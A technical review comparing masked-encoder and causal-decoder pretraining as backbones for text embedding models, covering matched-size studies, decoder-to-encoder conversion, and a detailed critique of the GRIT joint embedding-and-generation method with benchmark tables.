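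Comparing encoders with decoders on the leaderboard is just as difficult. The masked encoder multilingual-e5-large-instruct has a higher average than Linq-Embed-Mistral, which is more than ten times as large. That doesn't show that masked pretraining is better, since the encoder's base model, XLM-R, was designed for many languages, and Linq-Embed-Mistral's, Mistral 7B, mainly for English. The generative models in the first seven places don't show that masked pretraining is worse either, because no masked encoder in the top ten comes close to Llama 3.1 in both size and amount of pretraining text. Developers may choose generative backbones simply because companies have spent the most money on them. Only experiments that train both kinds of model at the same size and on the same text can separate the effect of the pretraining task from that of the investment.

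## Generative and masked pretraining compared on equal terms

In 2025 and 2026, three groups trained encoders and decoders of the same size on the same text. These comparisons help show whether decoders embed well because of next-token prediction or because developers have spent more on them.

Spending certainly matters. Portes, Jennings and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Capabilities of Large Language Models Scale with Pretraining FLOPs*, took decoders with 125 million to 7 billion parameters, pretrained on between 1 billion and 2 trillion tokens, and fine-tuned each on the same 500,000 examples from MS MARCO. They estimated the compute used in pretraining as

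$$C\approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. Average scores on the BEIR search datasets rose steadily with $C$. A small model could make up for its size with more text: 125 million parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens did as well as 1 billion parameters and 25 billion tokens, though by the formula the small model used at least six times as much compute. Models that were better at solving tasks from a prompt were also, almost without exception, better at retrieval after fine-tuning. But all of these models were decoders, so the results can't show whether masked pretraining would have made better use of the same compute.

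### Same size, same text

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained 38 models with 210 million, 610 million or 1 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model with CLM and four with MLM, one each at masking rates of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. They trained these 15 models on the same 100 billion tokens of English web text in the same order. The other 23 models combined the two objectives or were trained for different lengths of time.

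The team fine-tuned the models on 12 datasets, using six learning rates with five random seeds each, about 15,000 runs in total. Every model used bidirectional attention during fine-tuning, including those pretrained with causal attention. For retrieval, the team used a contrastive loss and mean pooling. The table gives the average scores with 40% masking.

| Task type | 210M: MLM / CLM | 610M: MLM / CLM | 1B: MLM / CLM |
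|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 84.9 / 82.8 | 87.0 / 83.6 | 88.2 / 82.7 |
| Finding names in a text | 92.1 / 92.2 | 92.2 / 92.7 | 92.5 / 92.5 |
| Marking the answer to a question | 49.4 / 39.3 | 62.8 / 42.1 | 70.3 / 44.5 |
| Retrieval | 75.8 / 72.8 | 79.6 / 76.2 | 80.0 / 78.7 |

MLM is clearly better at classification and at marking answers, and CLM is as good as MLM or slightly better at finding names. On retrieval, the task closest to embedding, MLM leads by 1 to 3 points. The lead seems to shrink in the largest model, but this depends on the masking rate. MLM's retrieval scores were highest with 50% masking at every size, and CLM trails those models by 4.2, 3.4 and 3.3 points.

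Most of the retrieval gap comes from MLDR, a dataset of long documents. At 610 million parameters, MLM leads by 7.1 points on MLDR, but by only 1.2 on Natural Questions and 1.8 on MS MARCO. A model pretrained with causal attention had at most 1,000 fine-tuning steps to learn to use later tokens, and so little training may lower its scores most on long documents. Consistent with this explanation, only 2,000 steps of additional MLM training raised the CLM model's MLDR score from 53.2 to 60.5, slightly above the original MLM model's 60.3, but did not improve its MS MARCO score.

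A hundred billion tokens is little training data by current standards. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models called Ettin on up to 2 trillion tokens. It has an encoder and a decoder at each of six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The encoder and decoder in each pair have the same architecture and training data, and differ only in their objective and attention. The 1-billion-parameter pair was trained on about 667 billion tokens because the team ran short of compute.

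The Ettin encoders and decoders are both strong models. The encoders match or beat ModernBERT, whose recipe they follow, and the largest decoder averages 59.0 on ten generative tasks, compared with 56.6 for Llama 3.2 1B. The encoders still beat the decoders on both encoder tasks that Weller and colleagues used to compare the pairs. They led by about 2 points at every size on MS MARCO retrieval, and by 2 to 4 points on MNLI, a classification task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each encoder with at least 68 million parameters also matched or beat the next larger decoder at retrieval, although that decoder had more than twice as many parameters.

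### The head start from next-token prediction

CLM's one clear advantage in the experiments of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues is that it learns faster at first. When they stopped training after 12,000 steps, or about 28 billion tokens, the 610-million-parameter CLM model scored 72.8 on retrieval and the MLM model 69.9. By 42,000 steps, MLM led 79.6 to 76.2.

A likely reason is that the two objectives extract different amounts of training signal from the same text. In a 1,000-token passage, CLM makes nearly 1,000 predictions, while MLM with 40% masking makes about 400. But each masked prediction can use the text on both sides, which seems to be a greater advantage in the long run.

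The team therefore tried CLM first and MLM second, keeping the total number of steps fixed. These are the results for the 610-million-parameter model:

| Share of steps spent on CLM | Retrieval, 12,000 steps | Retrieval, 42,000 steps | Classification, 42,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9 | 79.6 | 87.0 |
| About a quarter | 74.9 | 79.9 | 87.9 |
| Half | 75.2 | 79.7 | 87.6 |
| About three quarters | 75.0 | 79.8 | 87.1 |
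| All | 72.8 | 76.2 | 83.6 |

Starting with CLM gives the best result in every column. With a short training budget, it improves retrieval by 5 points. With the full budget, it improves retrieval by only 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error, although classification still gains almost a point. For a well-trained retriever, the order of the objectives made little difference as long as the last quarter of training was MLM.

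A later study, *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026), found that next-token prediction can also help an encoder that has already finished its pretraining. The study adapted ModernBERT and its French counterpart to biomedical text. One copy of each model trained with MLM throughout. Another switched to causal attention and next-token prediction, then returned to MLM for a tenth as long. Both copies saw the same data. On eight French tasks, the detour raised the average from 58.9 to 61.6 for the 150-million-parameter model and from 63.0 to 64.2 for the 350-million-parameter model. On 11 English tasks, the gains were only 0.3 to 0.8 points, perhaps because the English model had already seen biomedical text in its original pretraining.

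To find out where in the network the benefit arises, they repeated the smaller French run with some of its 22 layers frozen:

| Layers frozen | When | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.6 |
| Lowest eight | During next-token prediction | 59.3 |
| Middle seven | During next-token prediction | 61.2 |
| Lowest eight | During the return to MLM | 61.2 |
| None, MLM throughout | – | 58.9 |

The benefit nearly disappears when the lowest layers are frozen during next-token prediction, but remains when the middle layers are frozen instead. The lowest layers also don't need to change during the return to MLM. Touchent and de la Clergerie conclude that next-token prediction helps by changing these layers, and that MLM doesn't undo the change. However, they did not freeze the lowest layers of the model that used MLM throughout, so those layers may matter for learning any new subject, whatever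 the objective. The changed layers also didn't help on their own, since copying them into the MLM-only model slightly lowered its score on a diagnosis task.

The detour is some evidence for the reinforcement claim, since training on next-token prediction improved a model that would never generate text. But the model was fine-tuned for each task, and the tasks were classification and finding medical terms, so the gains may not extend to embeddings.

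### Can more training turn a decoder into an equal encoder?

Developers rarely choose between the two objectives from scratch, because large decoders already exist. They need to know whether an existing decoder can be trained to match an encoder of the same size. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that it can when they trained their 610-million-parameter CLM and MLM models for another 22,000 steps with MLM. The converted CLM model scored slightly higher on classification (88.4 against 87.5) and retrieval (80.7 against 80.5), and slightly lower on marking answers in a passage (66.6 against 67.7).

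Weller and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They trained the finished Ettin decoders for another 50 billion tokens on masked next-token prediction, the objective that BehnamGhader and colleagues used in LLM2Vec. The largest decoder got only a third of that. Weller and colleagues concluded that this does not make up for starting with the wrong objective. Their full results are less uniform:

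| Size | Retrieval: encoder | Retrieval: decoder | Retrieval: converted decoder | MNLI: encoder | MNLI: decoder | MNLI: converted decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 30.93 | 29.11 | 31.01 | 79.5 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| 32M | 35.13 | 32.93 | 34.66 | 83.4 | 80.4 | 80.9 |
| 68M | 38.17 | 36.12 | 37.87 | 87.0 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| 150M | 39.97 | 37.71 | 39.49 | 89.2 | 85.6 | 85.8 |
| 400M | 42.24 | 39.93 | 41.44 | 91.3 | 88.2 | 87.6 |
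| 1B | 43.35 | 41.70 | 43.24 | 91.8 | 89.9 | 89.0 |

Conversion barely helps on MNLI, and it makes the two largest models worse. On retrieval, it closes at least 65% of the gap at every size. At 1 billion parameters it closes 93%, leaving the converted decoder 0.11 points behind, and at 17 million the converted decoder is marginally ahead. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The near-tie at 1 billion parameters doesn't show that conversion works better in larger models, because the gap was widest at 400 million, the next size down.

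For embedding, the retrieval columns are more relevant. In MNLI the model reads both sentences together, as a cross-encoder does, and produces no separate vector for either. The two studies therefore largely agree about retrieval, and their real disagreement is about classification. Several differences in design could explain it:

| | Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 610M | Ettin, up to 400M |
|---|---|---|
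| Tokens in pretraining | 100 billion | 2 trillion |
| Tokens in conversion | 52 billion | 50 billion |
| Conversion as a share of pretraining | 52% | 2.5% |
| Tokens masked during conversion | 40% | 15% |
| Masked tokens predicted in conversion | about 21 billion | about 7.5 billion |
| Extra training for the encoder | The same 52 billion tokens | None |

The two teams converted their decoders with almost the same amount of text, but as a share of pretraining, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used about 20 times as much. Their decoder also had less to catch up with, since the encoder it was compared with had seen only 100 billion tokens. Weller and colleagues attribute the other team's result to this small pretraining budget, at which CLM's faster start still helps. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it by varying only the length of pretraining. Ettin's lower masking rate may also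 matter, because it gave the decoders only about a third as many masked tokens to learn from. The difference in the last row of the table, however, should have helped Ettin's converted decoder, which had more training than the encoder and still lost on MNLI.

The best way to convert a decoder also depends on the test. *BidirLM* (Boizard, Deschamps-Berger et al., 2026) removed the causal mask from two small decoders, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B, and compared ways of adapting them. Contrastive training alone beat masked training alone by more than 13 points on MTEB, but did worse on tasks with full fine-tuning, including a multilingual version of MNLI. Masked training followed by contrastive training matched or beat either one alone on every task. A study that only fine-tunes its models for classification can therefore miss most of what makes a converted decoder good at embedding.

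Conversion can also damage a model if the new text is too narrow. When Boizard and colleagues extended masked training on English text from 10 to 30 billion tokens, Gemma's score on Arabic retrieval fell by 7 points. They recovered much of the lost ability by averaging the converted model's weights about equally with those of the original decoder. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing the text for both phases from the same source.

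Converting an encoder into a decoder works much less well than the reverse. After further training on next-token prediction, the largest Ettin encoder averaged 52.2 on the generative tasks. This was 6.8 points below the decoder and only 1.5 points above the encoder's score without the extra training, when it generated text by filling in masked tokens at the end. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the converted encoder scored 18.9 and the decoder 32.0. A developer who wants one model for both embedding and generation would do better to start with a decoder, even though an encoder of the same size is slightly better at retrieval.

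### Separating the objective from the scale of pretraining

None of these matched comparisons used the long contrastive training that modern embedding models receive. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues left it out to save compute, and fine-tuned each model on at most 32,000 examples per dataset. Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, filled this gap. For Japanese and English, at 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, they compared three models:

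1. An encoder that they pretrained from scratch with MLM.
2. A decoder that they pretrained from scratch with CLM on the same text.
3. Sarashina2.2, an existing decoder with the same configuration as the second model, pretrained on about 10 trillion Japanese and English tokens.

The smaller models pretrained from scratch were trained on 10 billion tokens and the larger ones on 20 billion, while Sarashina was pretrained on 500 to 1,000 times as much text. All the models then received the same contrastive training, first on about 44 million loosely matched pairs and then on about a million better examples (somewhat fewer in Japanese). The decoders used bidirectional attention from the start of this training, with no masked phase beforehand. The table gives the average score over five task types and the retrieval score. The English tasks come from MTEB version 2 and the Japanese ones from a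 similar benchmark.

| Language and size | Average: encoder | Average: decoder | Average: Sarashina | Retrieval: encoder | Retrieval: decoder | Retrieval: Sarashina |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English 0.5B | 53.7 | 52.1 | 56.5 | 40.3 | 37.3 | 42.6 |
| English 1B | 54.8 | 52.9 | 57.6 | 42.3 | 39.0 | 44.9 |
| Japanese 0.5B | 62.1 | 57.1 | 62.8 | 61.1 | 50.2 | 55.5 |
| Japanese 1B | 63.5 | 61.5 | 66.4 | 60.5 | 56.4 | 65.0 |

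Comparing the first two models shows the effect of using MLM and an encoder design, and comparing the last two shows the effect of much heavier pretraining. For the 1-billion-parameter English models, the encoder scores 1.8 points higher than the decoder, while heavier pretraining adds 4.6 points. Heavier pretraining has the larger effect in all four settings, although the difference is small for the 0.5-billion-parameter Japanese models, where it adds 5.7 points and using an encoder with MLM adds 4.9.

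The two effects are also largest on different tasks. For the larger English models, the encoder's advantage over the decoder is greatest on retrieval, at 3.2 points, while heavier pretraining helps most on classification, at 7.1 points.

These results count against the strict transfer claim, that a decoder matches an encoder of the same size when both have the same pretraining text and contrastive training. They are consistent with a weaker claim, since a decoder pretrained without access to later tokens came within 2 points of the encoder in three of the four settings, and a decoder pretrained with ample resources beat an encoder pretrained with few in all four.

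Okada and colleagues did not test an encoder with 10 trillion tokens of pretraining. If the effects of the training objective and the amount of pretraining added up, such a model would score about 59.4 in English at 1 billion parameters, compared with Sarashina's 57.6. They may not add up, since heavy pretraining might make the choice of objective less important. But the Ettin encoders kept their lead after up to 2 trillion tokens, so decoders show little sign of catching up when both are trained on more text.

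Sarashina clearly lost to the encoder only on Japanese retrieval at the smaller size, where the encoder scored 5.6 points higher despite being trained on a thousandth of the text. Okada and colleagues take this as a reason to consider a compact encoder when retrieval is the priority. But the result may be specific to these models. The small Japanese encoder scored slightly higher on retrieval than the large one, and the small Sarashina scored 9.6 points lower than its larger version, compared with a difference of only 2.3 points in English.

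Unlike in the other two matched studies, the models here differ in more than their objective, which weakens the comparison. The encoder follows ModernBERT, in which two-thirds of the layers limit each token's attention to a window of 128 tokens, while the decoder follows Llama. To test whether Llama's design explained the decoder's lower score, Okada and colleagues trained English decoders with the Mistral and Qwen2.5 designs. These also scored below the encoder, by 1.0 and 1.9 points.

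### What the scale of pretraining buys

The amount of text doesn't fully explain the benefit of heavier pretraining. Okada and colleagues also adapted two other decoders of about 0.5 billion parameters: InstructLM, which had seen about 100 billion tokens, and Qwen2.5, which had seen about 18 trillion. After the same contrastive training, InstructLM scored about 57.7 on the English tasks and Qwen2.5 about 57.2, so 180 times as much text brought no advantage. Okada and colleagues suggest that the quality and mix of the text also matter. The two models also differ in design and tokenizer, so the result doesn't show that pretraining beyond 100 billion tokens is useless for embedding.

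The result from Okada and colleagues seems to conflict with that of Portes and colleagues, whose smallest decoder kept improving at retrieval up to 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining. One possible reason is that Portes and colleagues used only 500,000 contrastive examples, while Okada and colleagues used about 45 million. Long contrastive training may give a lightly pretrained model some of what a heavily pretrained one has already learned.

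The same difference might explain another conflict. Okada and colleagues applied their contrastive training to earlier checkpoints of the smaller English models, from about a quarter of the way and halfway through the first stage of pretraining. The encoder led by 2.1 points at the first checkpoint and 1.9 at the second, compared with 1.5 at the end. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found the reverse at similar budgets, with CLM well ahead on retrieval after 12 billion tokens. Perhaps an encoder early in pretraining has useful knowledge that brief fine-tuning doesn't bring out. No experiment has yet varied the amount of contrastive training to test this.

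Okada and colleagues also tracked how quickly contrastive training works. Before this training, cosine similarities from the 1-billion-parameter Sarashina correlated at 0.39 with human ratings of English sentence pairs. After 100 steps, the correlation was 0.84. Those 100 steps used about 410,000 pairs (4,096 per step), less than 1% of the first stage of contrastive training.

The model learned to use later tokens much more slowly. The share of attention on later positions was 0.39 after 100 steps and reached 0.62 only after 3,000. (It would be 0.5 if each token's attention were spread evenly over the text.) Most of the improvement in similarity therefore came before the model had fully adapted to bidirectional attention. This fits the evidence from LLM2Vec that pretrained decoders already contain much of the information an embedding needs, in a form that cosine similarity doesn't capture.

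However, sentence similarity is an easy test for this purpose. The 0.5-billion-parameter English decoders were pretrained on between 10 billion and 18 trillion tokens, yet their final correlations ranged only from 0.84 to 0.88. A fast rise in similarity scores is therefore a poor sign of how much a model gained from pretraining.

### No matched pairs above a billion parameters

The largest matched pairs in these studies have about 1 billion parameters, while the leading embedding models have 8 billion or more. The results so far show no clear trend to extrapolate to that size. In Ettin, the encoder's lead on retrieval stays near 2 points from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. In the experiments of Okada and colleagues, the encoder's average lead grows slightly with size in English but shrinks by more than half in Japanese.

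Weller and colleagues predict that an encoder with 3 billion parameters would probably beat the decoders at the top of MTEB, which have 7 billion or more. Nobody has trained one to check, in large part because of the compute required. Each 1-billion-parameter Ettin model took up to 40 days to train on four H100 GPUs. By the $6ND$ formula, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, as many as were used for Llama 3.1, would take about 180 times as much compute, and a matched comparison would need two such models.

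## GRIT: training one model on both tasks

Contrastive training can turn a decoder into a good embedding model, but it ruins the decoder's ability to generate text. Muennighoff and colleagues introduced GRIT in 2024, which keeps the next-token loss during contrastive training so that each step trains one set of weights on both tasks. They also trained embedding-only and generation-only models as controls, so their experiments properly test whether the two tasks can coexist in one model.

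### How the method works

The format of each input tells the model which task to do. An embedding input goes through four steps:

1. The software writes a marker that opens the user's turn, an instruction such as "Given a scientific paper title, retrieve the paper's abstract", an embed tag, and then the text itself.
2. The model processes all of this with bidirectional attention.
3. The software averages the last layer's hidden states over the tokens of the text. It leaves out the instruction and the markers, but these still affect the result, because the text's tokens attend to them.
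4. The contrastive loss compares the embedding with those of the other texts in the batch.

A generation input also starts with the user's marker and an instruction, followed by a marker that opens the assistant's turn and the response. For these inputs, the model uses causal attention and the language modelling head. The loss covers only the response and the end-of-text marker, so the model learns to answer instructions but not to write them.

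Documents in a search collection get the embed tag without an instruction, so one stored embedding can serve many kinds of query. In an example that Muennighoff and colleagues published with their code, the queries are the titles of the original Bitcoin paper and the GRIT paper, each with the instruction quoted above. The Bitcoin title's embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.61 to the Bitcoin abstract and 0.10 to the GRIT abstract. The GRIT title's embedding has a similarity of 0.53 to the GRIT abstract and 0.12 to the Bitcoin abstract.

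The total loss is a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRIT}}=\lambda_{\text{con}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}+\lambda_{\text{gen}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}$$

The two losses use separate examples, so the contrastive loss can have a much larger batch than the next-token loss.

The next-token loss can be averaged over tokens or over responses. In a batch with one response of 10 tokens and one of 990, the long response makes up 99% of the average if every token counts equally, and half if every response does. Counting responses equally can bias a model towards short answers. GRIT combines the two methods by splitting 256 responses into 8 groups of 32, averaging over the tokens in each group, and then averaging over the groups.

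GritLM 7B started from Mistral 7B, and training updated all its weights. Each of the 1,253 training steps used 2,048 embedding examples and 256 generation examples. The model went through the generation data once and the embedding data 1.36 times. The generation data came from Tülu 2, a collection of instructions and responses. The embedding data was a version of E5-Mistral's training set with 80,000 added examples from scientific papers. Muennighoff and colleagues released the models' weights and training logs but could not release this embedding data, so others can't repeat the final training exactly.

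### The joint model and its controls

Each control model trained for the same number of steps as the joint model but used only one of the two losses. The table gives average scores on the original English MTEB and on six generative tasks.

| Model | MTEB | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, before training | 40.5 | 41.1 |
| Embedding-only control | 66.8 | 7.6 |
| Generation-only control | 41.2 | 55.2 |
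| Joint model (GritLM 7B) | 66.8 | 55.5 |

On embedding, the joint model and its control are practically tied, scoring 66.76 and 66.82 before rounding. The joint model scores higher on 28 of the 56 datasets and lower on the other 28. A few of the gaps are large, but they go in both directions, as one would expect from chance differences between two equally good models. The control leads by 4.9 points on a task that involves clustering forum posts, and the joint model leads by 3.6 on a search task about debate topics.

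The generation scores need a closer look:

| Task | What it tests | Generation-only | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 57.5 | 57.6 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 52.0 | 57.5 |
| BBH | Hard reasoning tasks | 55.4 | 54.8 |
| TyDi QA | Questions in several languages | 56.6 | 55.4 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 34.5 | 32.8 |
| AlpacaEval | Open-ended requests, with GPT-4 as the judge | 75.4 | 74.8 |

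The joint model leads the control only because of GSM8K. It scores lower on four of the other five tasks, and without GSM8K the control would lead by 55.9 to 55.1. The GSM8K result is also imprecise. All the paper's GSM8K scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests a test of 200 problems. On a test that size, a score near 55 has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and a gap of 5.5 points is only 11 problems. The joint model is therefore about as good as the control, with no reliable difference between them.

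Muennighoff and colleagues chose the joint model's settings through a long series of experiments scored on the same benchmarks, which may have favoured that model slightly. The generation-only control has the same six scores as a generation-only model from the early experiments, so it probably did not benefit from the later tuning.

The joint model also used more compute than either control, because each of its training steps processes both kinds of data. This difference would matter only for the reinforcement claim. It doesn't weaken the coexistence claim, because each control saw as many examples of its own task as the joint model did, and training two separate models would have taken about as much compute as training the joint one.

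Neither control learned the other task. Training on about 320,000 responses raised Mistral's MTEB score by only 0.7 points and its retrieval score from 13.2 to 13.7. Learning to write responses to instructions therefore did almost nothing to make the model's hidden states useful as embeddings.

### Attention and pooling

Muennighoff and colleagues tested most of GRIT's settings one at a time, and usually adopted the best value before testing the next. Scores therefore rise from one experiment to the next, and can be compared only within an experiment. The first experiment compared types of attention and pooling. Weighted-mean pooling gives later tokens more weight, which suits causal attention.

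| Training | Attention for embedding | Pooling | MTEB | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding only | Causal | Weighted mean | 60.0 | – |
| Embedding only | Bidirectional | Mean | 61.8 | – |
| Joint | Causal | Last token | 61.2 | 53.0 |
| Joint | Causal | Weighted mean | 62.8 | 52.8 |
| Joint | Bidirectional | Mean | 64.0 | 52.9 |

Using bidirectional attention for embedding improves embedding by 1 to 2 points and doesn't affect generation, so one set of weights can learn to work with two attention patterns. Generation still needs causal attention. When Muennighoff and colleagues used bidirectional attention on the instruction and causal attention on the response in a generation-only model, its score fell from 55.2 to 50.7.

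As a result, GritLM computes different hidden states for the same text in its two modes. The difference complicates GRIT's caching experiments, which reuse the computation from one mode in the other.

All three joint models in the table scored more than 2 points below the generation-only model's 55.2. Muennighoff and colleagues attribute this to a poor choice of loss settings, which they later corrected. Joint training therefore doesn't automatically preserve both abilities.

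### Training data

The choice of embedding data had a larger effect than the choice of attention. Muennighoff and colleagues compared three datasets in joint training:

| Embedding data | MTEB | Retrieval | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDI | 64.0 | 50.3 | 52.9 |
| MEDI2, their version of MEDI with better negatives | 64.7 | 53.6 | 53.8 |
| E5 | 66.0 | 55.3 | 53.8 |

In one example from MEDI, the query asks which two plates form the San Andreas Fault, and the negative document correctly says that the fault is the boundary between the Pacific Plate and the North American Plate. The contrastive loss therefore trains the model to push a correct answer away from the question. In a similar example from E5, the negative is a passage about the Caribbean Plate, so it is on a related subject but doesn't answer the question.

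E5 has instructions only for queries, even in tasks such as sentence similarity, where MTEB tests the model with an instruction on both texts. Muennighoff and colleagues argue that this mismatch is harmless because cosine similarity is transitive, meaning that if A is similar to B and B to C, then A is similar to C. This isn't true in general. Two embeddings that each have a similarity of 0.9 to a third can have a similarity of only 0.62 to each other. Still, the good results with E5 show that the mismatch did little harm in practice.

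Generation-only models trained on Tülu 2 averaged 55.2, compared with 47.4 for UltraChat and 37.7 for OpenAssistant, two other collections of conversations. Muennighoff and colleagues credit Tülu 2's wider range of tasks, but add that its creators may have tuned it on nearly the same tests.

The format of the data also matters. A format with an extra end-of-text marker after the user's turn reduced the programming score from 34.5 to zero, because it made the model more likely to stop writing too early.

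### Batch size and loss weights

Increasing the embedding batch from 256 to 4,096 examples raised the joint model's MTEB average from 63.2 to 64.2 and its retrieval score from 51.4 to 52.8. Its generation score barely changed, from 53.4 to 53.3. Negatives are harder to tell from the correct match when they all come from the same dataset as the query. Building batches this way raised the retrieval score from 54.9 to 56.2 but left the MTEB average at 66.0.

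A smaller embedding would reduce storage. When Muennighoff and colleagues added a layer that shrinks the embedding from 4,096 numbers to 1,024, the MTEB score fell only from 62.7 to 62.1. They left this layer out to keep the final model simple.

GRIT balanced the two tasks by keeping the ratio of the weighted contrastive loss to the weighted next-token loss above 1 at the first training step. The contrastive loss had the larger weighted value because Mistral was already extensively trained on next-token prediction, while the contrastive task was new to it. The contrastive loss falls very quickly, so both losses were close to 1 for most of training.

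| How the next-token loss is averaged | Loss ratio at the first step | MTEB | Generation | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over all tokens | 2.4 | 66.1 | 54.4 | 48.5 |
| Over all tokens | 6.0 | 66.5 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| Mixed, in groups of 32 responses | 4.1 | 66.7 | 55.4 | 57.0 |

The last setting has the best average on both tasks, but GSM8K again accounts for all of the gain in generation. Averaged over the other five generation tasks, the score falls from 55.6 in the first row to 55.1 in the last. These small differences could be due to chance, so they don't show whether giving the contrastive loss more weight makes the model worse at writing.

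The size of the groups has a clearer effect. With groups of 4 responses instead of 32, the AlpacaEval score fell from 74.7 to 67.6, and the median response length fell from 941 to 865. Judges in such tests tend to prefer longer answers, so part of the drop in score may reflect length rather than quality.

### A gain that disappeared with better data

In some of the early experiments, joint training gave better embeddings than embedding-only training, which seems to support the reinforcement claim. The table compares MTEB scores for each dataset.

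| Embedding data | Attention | Embedding-only | Joint | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDI | Causal | 60.0 | 62.8 | +2.8 |
| MEDI | Bidirectional | 61.8 | 64.0 | +2.2 |
| MEDI2 | Causal | 61.7 | 63.2 | +1.5 |
| Final data and settings | Bidirectional | 66.8 | 66.8 | 0.0 |

The gain of 2.8 points may be partly an artefact of the instructions used in testing. Muennighoff and colleagues scored the embedding-only model with instructions written for an older model, Instructor. When they scored one MEDI2 model with both sets of instructions, it got 59.6 with the old ones and 61.1 with their own. If they used their own for the joint model, the wording alone could account for about half of its lead. The MEDI2 comparison seems to avoid this problem, which makes its 1.5 points the more trustworthy figure. (The embedding-only MEDI2 model appears to have used causal attention, like the MEDI model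 in the same set of tests.)

The gain disappears with the final data. The next-token loss may have kept the weights closer to those of the original Mistral, limiting the damage from bad negatives such as the San Andreas passage. With cleaner data, there would be less damage to prevent. Or the generation examples may have given the model practice in following instructions, which the more varied E5 data already provided. The final models also had a larger embedding batch than most of the earlier ones, so better data may not be the only reason the gain disappeared. No experiment separates these explanations.

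Muennighoff and colleagues cite the MEDI2 gain when they discuss why GRIT works. They say their results confirm that generation and embedding are "two sides of the same coin", since both require a deep understanding of language and differ only in how they express it.

The tie with the controls shows only that the two tasks can share 7 billion weights without making performance on either worse. That would also be true if the network had enough room for two largely separate skills. If the tasks were as closely related as the metaphor suggests, we might expect training on one to help with the other, but the controls show almost no such transfer. The only sign of help in the paper is the gain with MEDI and MEDI2, which disappeared in the strongest model.

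A defender of the metaphor could reply that the shared understanding comes from pretraining, and that each control only lacks the right way to express it. This fits the evidence that a short adaptation can turn a decoder into an embedding model. Muennighoff and colleagues similarly suggest that a small number of weights may act as a switch that prepares the final hidden states for either pooling or the language modelling head. They did not look for such a switch, and left what happens inside GritLM to future work.

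### Does skill at generation predict skill at embedding?

Muennighoff and colleagues also suggest that a backbone's generative ability predicts its embedding quality after training better than its embedding quality beforehand does. If this holds in general, developers could choose the best available generator as their backbone. The evidence comes from three backbones trained with GRIT for only 100 steps. The generation score of untrained Llama 2 7B comes from their preprint.

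| Backbone | Generation before | MTEB before | MTEB after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 41.1 | 40.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.2 | – | 48.2 |
| GPT-J 6B | 13.3 | 45.2 | 51.9 |

Mistral is the best generator and becomes the best embedding model, although GPT-J starts out ahead of it on MTEB. But GPT-J ends up 3.7 points ahead of Llama 2, a much better generator. Generative ability therefore predicts the order correctly for two of the three pairs, both of which include Mistral. The LLM2Vec experiments showed that Mistral is unusual in tolerating bidirectional attention without any training, and this could give it an advantage in such a short run.

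The training settings were also poor. After the 100 steps, Mistral's MMLU score had fallen from 60.1 to 35.0, so the test may partly measure how well each backbone withstands bad settings.

Results from larger studies are more mixed. Portes and colleagues found a close link between how well models solve tasks from a prompt and how well they retrieve after fine-tuning, but both improved with more pretraining. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) tests generative skill more directly. It compares pairs of language models in which one has had extra reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Both models get identical embedding training, with three random seeds. The paper argues that reinforcement learning refines how a model works towards an answer while preserving the knowledge and the relationships between meanings that it learned in pretraining. If so, a model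 could become much better at reasoning in words without becoming a better starting point for embedding.

### A larger model with a lower embedding score

Muennighoff and colleagues also trained GritLM 8x7B from Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model with 47 billion parameters that uses 13 billion per token. It averages 65.7 on generation, 10 points more than GritLM 7B, but its MTEB score of 65.7 is about a point lower. The gap is larger on retrieval, where it scores 55.1 and GritLM 7B scores 57.4.

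The likely cause is the larger model's embedding batch, which was cut from 2,048 to 256 examples because of limited compute. In the batch-size experiment, increasing the batch from 256 to 4,096 added 1.0 point to the MTEB score, which is similar to the gap between the two GritLM models. But no one trained the larger model with the larger batch to check.

The 8x7B model also has no single-task controls of the same size. It is good at both tasks, but the experiments don't show whether a specialised version would have been better at either.

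### Reranking and examples in the prompt

If embedding and generation draw on the same understanding of language, a generator's abilities might also help it search. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in two ways.

The first was the reranking test described earlier, in which GritLM reordered its own top ten results and its average retrieval score rose from 57.4 to 57.9. The conclusion of the 2025 version of the paper puts the improvement at "around 10%", but the reported scores don't support that. The average rose by less than 1%, and the largest gain on any dataset was about 3%. The preprint counts improvements on "15 out of 16 retrieval datasets", while its table lists 15 datasets and shows improvements on 14. (The table's 16th row is the average.)

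The second test was few-shot prompting, which includes a worked example of the task in the prompt and often helps generative models. When Muennighoff and colleagues added one example to GritLM's embedding instructions, scores fell on 10 of 12 datasets. On ArguAna, a counterargument search task, the score fell from 63.2 to 51.7. They also trained a model on MEDI2 with examples in about 5% of its embedding instructions. That model avoided such large losses on retrieval but still gained little from the examples.

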